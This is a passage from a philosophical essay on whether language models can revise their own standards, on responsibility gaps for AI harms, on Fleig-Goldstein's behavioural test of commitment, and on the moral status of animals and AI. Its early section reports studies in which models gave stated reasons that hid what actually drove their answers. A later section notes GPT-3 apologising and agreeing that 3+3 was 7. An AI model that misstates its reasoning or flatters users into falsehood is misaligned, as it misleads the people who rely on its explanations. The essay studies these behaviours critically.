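*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) puts language models lower on the scale. It defines *functional agency* as autonomy in choosing means to a given goal, which is weaker than autonomy in choosing goals. It also ranks the ways systems adapt. Language models adapt by context, adjusting their responses to the conversation without changing their internal parameters, while people can also adapt by reflection, for example by recognising that a model of the world is wrong and discarding it. The unchanged parameters matter less here than they may seem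 to, because a criterion in the text of a conversation could serve as a standard just as well as a number inside the network, provided the model really judges by it.

### Do the criteria do anything?

The model may have written a better second draft because second drafts tend to be better, and produced the criteria only because the hospital asked for some. The reasons a language model states can differ from what determines its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models began to favour (A), and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In a 2025 study by researchers at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often changed its answer to follow a hint, but mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Like the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings, the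 models gave reasons that had little to do with their choices. Newer models may do better, and these experiments concerned answers to questions rather than criteria for drafts, but the results are a good reason not to assume that the stated criteria guided the leaflet's second draft.

Researchers can at least test a language model in a way that nobody could test the birdwatcher, by editing its notes halfway through the task. They could delete the remark about healthy readers and put back the ban on numbers. If the next draft still explains the reader's chances, the written criteria probably had no effect. If the numbers disappear, the criteria govern what the model writes.

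That would meet only half of Kahl's definition, because a model that obeys any criterion it finds in its notes is like the patient with the implanted maxim. So the researchers could next keep the remark about healthy readers but follow it with a criterion against ever telling people how likely they are to be ill. If the model treats the remark as a reason at all, it should object to the criterion, or at least notice that the two don't fit.

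They could also change the facts by setting the case at the specialist clinic, where 300 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The same test would find 270 of them and raise about 28 false alarms, so roughly nine in ten people who got the leaflet would be ill. The model's argument against its first draft would be much weaker. If it still struck out the ban on numbers and justified this in the same words, it would be repeating an objection from its training rather than responding to the facts about these patients.

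A model that passed all three tests would have changed a criterion because of evidence against that criterion, which the self-editing screening program could not do. Kahl could reply that the criterion was never part of L, but then he would have to identify the standard that the model used and could not revise, and the training score is a poor candidate. His claim fits the systems in the table well. Whether it holds for language models in use is still an open question, and the answer depends more on experiments than on the definition of an agent.

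Even a successful revision might be shallow. Suppose the hospital had asked for the leaflet that would bring the most people back for a second appointment, and the model found that the most alarming leaflet would do that best. It might refuse to write that leaflet, or tell the hospital that attendance was the wrong measure. It would probably be relying on a rule learned in training against frightening people needlessly, and it is much less clear what could make it give up that rule. The board member who thinks untreated illness is bad is in a similar position.

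The model's revision also doesn't last as long as a person's. The birdwatcher gave up counting for good, but the next person who asks the model for a leaflet is as likely as the first to get one without numbers, unless somebody saves the model's notes and gives them back to it.

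## What follows for responsibility and moral status?

If the hospital had printed the first draft of its leaflet, many healthy people might have spent weeks believing they were ill. Any of them could reasonably ask who was responsible. A language model wrote the misleading sentences, its makers had never heard of the hospital, and the staff member who asked for a leaflet had not asked for those sentences.

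### When nobody could have predicted the harm

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this sort of problem a *responsibility gap*. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine answers for what it does. Matthias argued that this stops being fair when a machine keeps learning, because neither of them can then predict how it will behave. Society could give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that its usual ideas of responsibility will sometimes leave nobody to answer for a harm. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, explains the worry using two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. The best AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, so nobody may meet either condition. Kiener thinks the challenge is real but describes it as an abundance of responsibility, not a gap.

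Kahl calls the gap "largely a misdiagnosis". He argues that responsibility follows control over a system's standards, so it stays with the people who define and govern them. He tells company boards that responsibility can even become more concentrated in those people, citing the *Caremark* doctrine, a rule of American company law under which directors can be liable for failing to oversee their company.

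His reply works well for the screening program. The engineers chose to score it by accuracy. They could not have predicted which patients it would miss, but a few minutes' arithmetic would have shown them that this score favours flagging nobody when a disease is rare.

Kahl's answer works less well when the score is sensible. Suppose the hospital counts a missed patient as heavily as five false alarms, and the program learns from old records that people tested in the mobile clinic are rarely sick. That was true while the clinic visited a factory with a young workforce. Then the clinic starts visiting a retirement home, and the program misses four sick people there. Kahl would hold the people who set the score responsible, but the score was fine. This case is much closer to what worried Matthias.

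*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) distinguishes three senses of responsibility: being the author of an action and liable for it, having a duty of care for some task, and having to justify one's conduct with good reasons. Perhaps nobody was the author of the four misses, but the hospital still had a duty to look after those patients, and it still has to explain why it trusted the program. *When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) also analyses the responsibility of people who use medical AI partly in terms of due diligence. A diligent hospital would presumably have checked the program again when the clinic changed its route.

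If the hospital had made every reasonable check and the program had still missed four people, there might be nobody to blame. If the program isn't responsible, it doesn't follow that somebody else is. People don't find it puzzling, for instance, that nobody is responsible for an avalanche.

A responsibility gap would be more troubling if the machine had done something morally wrong, which an avalanche cannot do. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that a machine could in principle do wrong. She distinguishes beings whose actions can be morally wrong from beings that can also be responsible for them, and she thinks this distinction helps to identify genuine responsibility gaps. But she also argues that present AI systems have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. If she is right, the program did nothing morally wrong, even though its misses harmed the patients.

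### A standard that nobody wrote

Kahl's reply is harder to defend when nobody controls the standard. The hospital may have ended up using accuracy because organisations copied one another, without anyone ever choosing it. Suppose also that the contract forbids the hospital to change the score, and that the supplier would lose its regulator's certificate if it changed the score. The regulator took its own test from international guidance. If responsibility follows control over the standard, it seems that nobody is responsible for the ten missed patients, so there is again a responsibility gap.

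Kahl accepts in the duck article that some standards have no identifiable author. In another article, whose abstract appears on PhilPeople, he defines *delegated discretion* as a condition in which an institution keeps making decisions even though nobody in the chain can operate the framework that governs them. He criticizes earlier legal theories for assuming that such control must lie somewhere, but he seems to assume the same thing in his reply to Matthias.

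Kahl has a better answer in *Authority without Authorship*, where he attaches responsibility to designing and maintaining the arrangements by which people delegate decisions. The hospital manager did not choose accuracy as the standard and cannot change it. But she signed the contract that lets this standard determine who gets a further examination, and she can stop using the program. She can therefore be answerable for relying on that standard.

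This answer accounts for much of the responsibility, but only if control over the *use* of a standard matters as well as control over the standard itself. The manager may be at fault for not reporting the missed patients, the supplier for not asking about them, and the regulator for not reviewing its test in ten years. Each fault is small, and together they may still not add up to full responsibility for ten untreated people. Such a gap doesn't depend on learning machines, since any large bureaucracy can produce one with paper forms.

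The hospital could appoint someone to take the blame. Kahl objects to this in a submission to Singapore's media regulator, also on PhilPeople, distinguishing being assigned responsibility from being answerable. A new "head of AI" may be formally responsible for every decision and still be unable to reconstruct or justify any of them.

A person may have real power over each decision but none over the standard behind it. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes someone who can override an AI system, is encouraged by her employers to do so, and remains answerable for the outcome. But she never judges the terms the decision depends on, because she has adopted them from the system. A doctor who reviews the program's list of patients every morning might be in this position. She can add or remove any name, but she always starts from a list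 ranked by someone else's score.

The doctor still seems responsible for the names she removes. A nurse who invents a temperature to fill a gap in a chart is responsible for doing so, even though she did not write the rule about charts and cannot change it. People can therefore be responsible for what they do within a standard they don't control, so Kahl's principle is an incomplete account of human responsibility.

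The principle is also hard to reconcile with Kahl's claim in *Episodic Agency* that most human action follows inherited norms. The engineer who chose accuracy because everybody reports it was following an inherited norm too. If that excuses the program, it is unclear why it doesn't excuse her. The natural answer is that she could have questioned the norm and the program could not. But that answer makes her responsible because of an ability she had on an ordinary working day, and *Episodic Agency* argues against this kind of standing capacity.

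### Keeping a commitment under pressure

Kahl asks whether a system can change its standards, while Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, asks how firmly it keeps to them. He argues that a system can be accountable for breaking a norm only if it is committed to that norm, and that commitment differs from conformity. A driver who has never been in a hurry may keep to the speed limit without being committed to it. A driver who breaks the limit, accepts that she was wrong, and slows down next time is committed to it, so it makes sense to blame her.

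Fleig-Goldstein looks for a behavioural test for commitments because he thinks it won't be feasible any time soon to find them by looking inside a language model for beliefs about what it ought to do. Researchers have trained probes to detect from a model's internal activity whether it takes a sentence to be true, but the probes can fail when someone simply negates the sentence.

The test builds on *resource-rationality*. A strategy is resource-rational if no other strategy would serve a given goal better in a given environment for a system with the same constraints. A constraint is any fact about the system that limits its performance, such as a small memory, an empty stomach or a misleading instruction. Every system is resource-rational relative to *some* set of constraints, because an investigator can keep identifying facts about it that explain its mistakes. The test depends on what happens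 when the investigator changes those constraints.

A system has a *meta-reflective capacity* towards a goal if it still does as well as its constraints allow after they change. Suppose a chess program that can look five moves ahead uses the best rule of thumb for that limit. Its owner then gives it enough computing power to look 50 moves ahead, and a different rule would now be better. If the program keeps the old rule, it may play no worse than before, but it lacks this capacity because it could now play better. A program also lacks the capacity if it breaks down when its owner takes memory away, even though a simpler way of playing would still have worked.

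Unchanged performance can be hard to interpret. A student who does as well in 45 minutes as she used to in an hour has adapted to a new constraint, whereas doing as well on blue paper as on white requires no adaptation. Fleig-Goldstein mentions ducks that keep up their speed against a current by paddling harder under the water. In such cases an investigator has to look for signs of the extra work, or strengthen the current until the ducks slow down.

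Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for commitment to a goal, and that we can measure the strength of the commitment by which constraints defeat the capacity. He uses vegans as an example.

| Vegan | Eats meat out of politeness | Eats meat when very hungry with nothing else available | Eats meat when starving on a desert island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
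| Strict | No | No | Yes |
| Absolute | No | No | No |

All three are committed to avoiding animal products, but to different degrees. Let B(x) be the set of constraints under which person x stops doing as well as possible. Then x is more committed than y when B(x) is a proper subset of B(y), meaning that every constraint that has this effect on x also has it on y, and at least one other constraint has it only on y. This order is only partial. If one woman eats meat only when a restaurant serves nothing else, and another eats it only to avoid an awkward scene, neither set contains the other, and there is no answer to which woman is more committed.

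Two castaways might both eat meat to survive, one thinking it wrong and the other thinking that a sensible vegan rule makes an exception for survival. Fleig-Goldstein says they would respond differently to help. A drug that gave people more grit might stop the first from eating meat, but it would make no difference to the second, who already does everything her rule requires.

On this account, some animals have commitments. A dog that resists food on the table only while its owner is watching has a very weak one. A dog that resists for longer, or resists better food, has a stronger one, even if it learned to resist through rewards and punishments. Fleig-Goldstein thinks dogs' commitments are too weak for anyone to hold dogs morally responsible. He adds that a dog's guilty look is no evidence that it knows it has done wrong, since experiments have found that dogs give this look when they expect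 a scolding, whether or not they have done anything.

He makes similar comparisons between machines. When a user told GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, that 3 + 3 was 7, it would often apologise and agree. Its successor GPT-4 stuck to 6. He counts this as a limited but genuine commitment to the norms of arithmetic, because GPT-4 kept the right answer under pressure that often led GPT-3 to abandon it. Many image generators, when asked for a room with no elephant in it, drew an elephant. After a complaint they apologised and drew another, which is stronger evidence against commitment than the first mistake alone.

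Even a fairly strong commitment has limits, and people treat some limits differently from others. Nobody should blame a driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking her dangerously. If she misses it because she is upset about work, she deserves a ticket. If she keeps driving drunk, she should lose her licence, because she has shown that she isn't a competent driver. Fleig-Goldstein suggests that the difference depends mainly on how far we can reasonably expect someone to overcome the limit. People have no settled practice for dealing with some of the limits that machines have. For example, some image classifiers mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign after changes to the picture that people can't see.

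He accepts that, on his account, some surprising things have weak commitments. A toaster that fetched bread when it was empty, and ordered more when the bread box was empty too, would be committed to making toast. He even allows that a stream that changes course around a fallen tree has something like a weak commitment. He can accept these cases because he doesn't think a weak commitment makes anything responsible.

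The account has more trouble with wicked people. Under it, someone who breaks a norm without being committed to it is incompetent, and so not morally accountable. But a professional killer may have no commitment to the norm against murder and still be able to carry out his contracts under the most difficult conditions. Fleig-Goldstein would still lock him up, but as a form of exclusion rather than deserved punishment. He acknowledges that his account does not accommodate people who are both competent and beyond forgiveness, and invites others to extend it.

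The test also holds the goal fixed, so a system could pass without ever revising a standard. Suppose engineers halved the screening program's memory and corrupted some of its records, and it still reached the highest accuracy possible under those conditions. It would have shown a commitment to accuracy while still flagging hardly anyone.

A real revision could look like weakness. Before the birdwatcher went to the hedge, she presumably kept up her list through rain and colds. If an experimenter takes the list as her goal, the hedge is just another thing that can stop her, like a broken leg. Fleig-Goldstein could separate the two as he separates the castaways, since she would count again once her leg had healed, but no amount of determination would make her count after the hedge. On his account, this suggests that she had always been committed to a narrower goal, such as counting species as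 long as it did the birds no harm. But she also stopped counting on empty marshes, where that goal would have let her continue.

So the two criteria identify different failings. The student who halved the pass mark after failing would do badly on Fleig-Goldstein's test, and the screening program does badly on Kahl's. A responsible person probably needs some of each ability, because she has to keep her standards when following them is merely difficult and give them up when they are wrong. She can't use either criterion to work out which of these situations she is in.

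### What people owe to a duck

A being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake. People may have a duty not to scratch a neighbour's car, but they owe that duty to the neighbour. If they have a duty not to kick his dog, they may owe it to the dog itself.

Semler describes moral agents as actors and beings with moral status as recipients. Most adults are both. A three-month-old baby is only a recipient, since nobody can ask it to justify itself, but people owe it a great deal. People also owe something to a man with advanced dementia, who, unlike the baby, will not be able to reflect on his standards one day. The prospect of such reflection could therefore explain why the baby matters, but not why the man does.

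Korsgaard's view of animals is a good test of whether moral status depends on standard revision, because she makes so much of normative self-government and denies that other animals have it. Kant thought that people have duties about animals but owe them only to themselves and other people. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues on Kantian grounds that people owe duties to the animals themselves. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

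1. Things can be good or bad for an animal, and the animal experiences them that way, as when it is drawn to food or feels pain.
2. When people pursue what is good for them, they treat it as worth pursuing, and as something that others have reason to respect.
3. They make this claim for many things that are good for them simply as animals, such as food and freedom from pain.
4. So they cannot consistently deny that the good of other animals matters too.

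Korsgaard accepts that only rational beings can make moral laws and hold one another to them. But a law can also protect those who had no part in making it. For example, a parliament can ban cruelty to horses even though horses can't vote.

A Kantian could object to the third step that a man's comfort matters only because he, a self-governing being, has chosen to pursue it. This seems wrong about toothache. His tooth hurts before he has endorsed anything, and if he were too delirious to endorse anything, his dentist would still have a reason to numb it, apparently because the pain is bad for him, as it would be for a dog.

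On Korsgaard's account, the preening that Kahl's philosopher watched supports the duck's moral status, because keeping its feathers in order is part of what is good for a duck. A duck soaked in crude oil can no longer keep water off its skin, and it feels the cold. Being cold can be bad for the duck even if it never asks whether warmth is the right goal.

Other philosophers reach the same conclusion more directly from *sentience*, the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that the question about animals was whether they could suffer, not whether they could reason or talk. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Peter Singer argued that similar suffering deserves equal consideration, whichever being experiences it. Dung describes the view that sentience determines moral status as dominant, though philosophers agree more widely that sentience is sufficient for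 moral status than that it is necessary.

Singer and Korsgaard still disagree about whether a great benefit to many animals can outweigh a harm to one. Singer thinks it can. Korsgaard thinks that whatever is good must be good for somebody, and that it makes little sense to add up what is good for different creatures. So they could disagree about whether to cull some ducks to save the rest from disease. But both think that each duck counts, whether or not it could revise its standards.

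### Moral status without feelings

Some philosophers think that agency could give a being moral status even if it felt nothing. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will matter morally in the near future. They discuss two routes to moral status, consciousness and *robust agency*, which Fleig-Goldstein summarises as the capacity to pursue goals through states like beliefs and desires.

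Their report distinguishes several levels of such agency. An intentional agent acts on beliefs, desires and intentions. A reflective agent can also have attitudes towards those states, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does towards his craving. A rational agent can also assess those states and decide which to act on. Intentional agency doesn't require revising standards, since an agent could spend its life pursuing a single desire it never questioned. Rational agency comes closest to requiring it, because an agent that assesses its desires must be able to reject some of them. Even then, it could judge them all by one standard that never changed.

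Dung examines which parts of agency might matter morally, without claiming that any of them does. A system that never seeks or avoids anything has no interests of the relevant kind, but seeking and avoiding things is not enough to make its interests matter morally. An ability to plan far ahead adds long-term interests, which may be part of what makes it bad to die, but an interest does not become morally important just because it is long-term. The most promising candidate is the ability to reflect on one's interests and endorse them, because a being that does this cares about them.

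The birdwatcher's father passes that test, although he has never given up his list. So even this demanding version of the agency route requires endorsement but not revision. The objection that his endorsement is genuine only if he could have given the list up relies on the disputed premise in the Kantian argument for Kahl's threshold, which is no easier to defend here.

It is also hard to see why endorsement should matter in a system that feels nothing. If the system's goal fails, it feels nothing unpleasant, and a sceptic will say that nothing bad has happened to it. Defenders can reply that people can also be harmed without feeling it. A woman whose friends mock her behind her back has lost something she cares about, even if she never finds out. This reply has some force, but she is conscious and would be hurt if she knew. It is much less certain that a system that could never feel hurt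 can be harmed in this way.

Later writers disagree about whether any machine has started along this route. Semler argues that existing AI systems lack mental states, both on theories that attribute such states because this helps predict behaviour and on theories that require internal representations. If so, these systems fall short even of the intentional level. Fleig-Goldstein credits language models with real but limited commitments, and suggests that if belief is a kind of commitment, his test might reveal beliefs too. But he says he is concerned with a more demanding kind of agency than Long and colleagues are, the kind that makes a being a fitting subject for praise and blame and for privileges that other beings with moral status lack. People can lose a driving licence, for example, by being undependable, but it would still be wrong to torture them.

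### From "it only maintains itself" to "nothing is owed to it"

Kahl's distinction is about responsibility and authority, and it doesn't require him to deny that ducks matter morally. But someone who calls something a maintenance system could easily start to think that people owe it nothing.

Even if a maintenance system isn't answerable to anyone, it doesn't follow that it has no claims on anyone. A baby and a man with dementia aren't answerable to anyone either, but they have claims on other people. The inference may come from seeing morality as a bargain that protects only those who can keep their side of it, but few people who hold that view are willing to apply it to their own children.

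A maintenance system's interests may be its own even if its standards came from evolution or a designer. A woman's aversion to being burned also came from evolution, and she can't revise it, but nobody would treat that as a reason to care less about her burns.

Kahl's claim that maintenance systems are not epistemic agents does not show that they lack moral status, though the word "agent" can suggest that it does. The kind of agency that can give a being moral status begins with beliefs and desires, which a system could have without being able to revise its standards. A being that fails every test of agency could also still be sentient. Anyone arguing that people owe nothing to a system has to address both possibilities, and showing that its standards are fixed is not enough to rule out either one.

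People probably owe nothing to the hospital's screening program, because there is no good evidence that it feels or wants anything. That reason would be just as strong if the program could edit its own scoring rule. The version that raised the weight on missed patients month by month did edit its rule, and it would be strange to think that switching it off became wrong in the fifth month.

People can be responsible for what a system does without the system being a mere tool. A farmer who trains a sheepdog is responsible if it bites a walker, but he still owes the dog food and a dry place to sleep. Someone could therefore accept Kahl's whole reply to Matthias and still think a machine matters for its own sake.

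Control over a sentient creature's standards may even increase what people owe it. Poultry companies have bred meat chickens to grow very fast, and the birds kept for breeding have such large appetites that they would become unhealthy if they ate as much as they wanted. Farmers therefore ration their food, which leaves the birds hungry for much of their lives. The birds inherited that appetite and cannot revise it. Because the companies chose it, they are responsible for it on Kahl's principle, and on Korsgaard's view that responsibility includes having wronged the birds.
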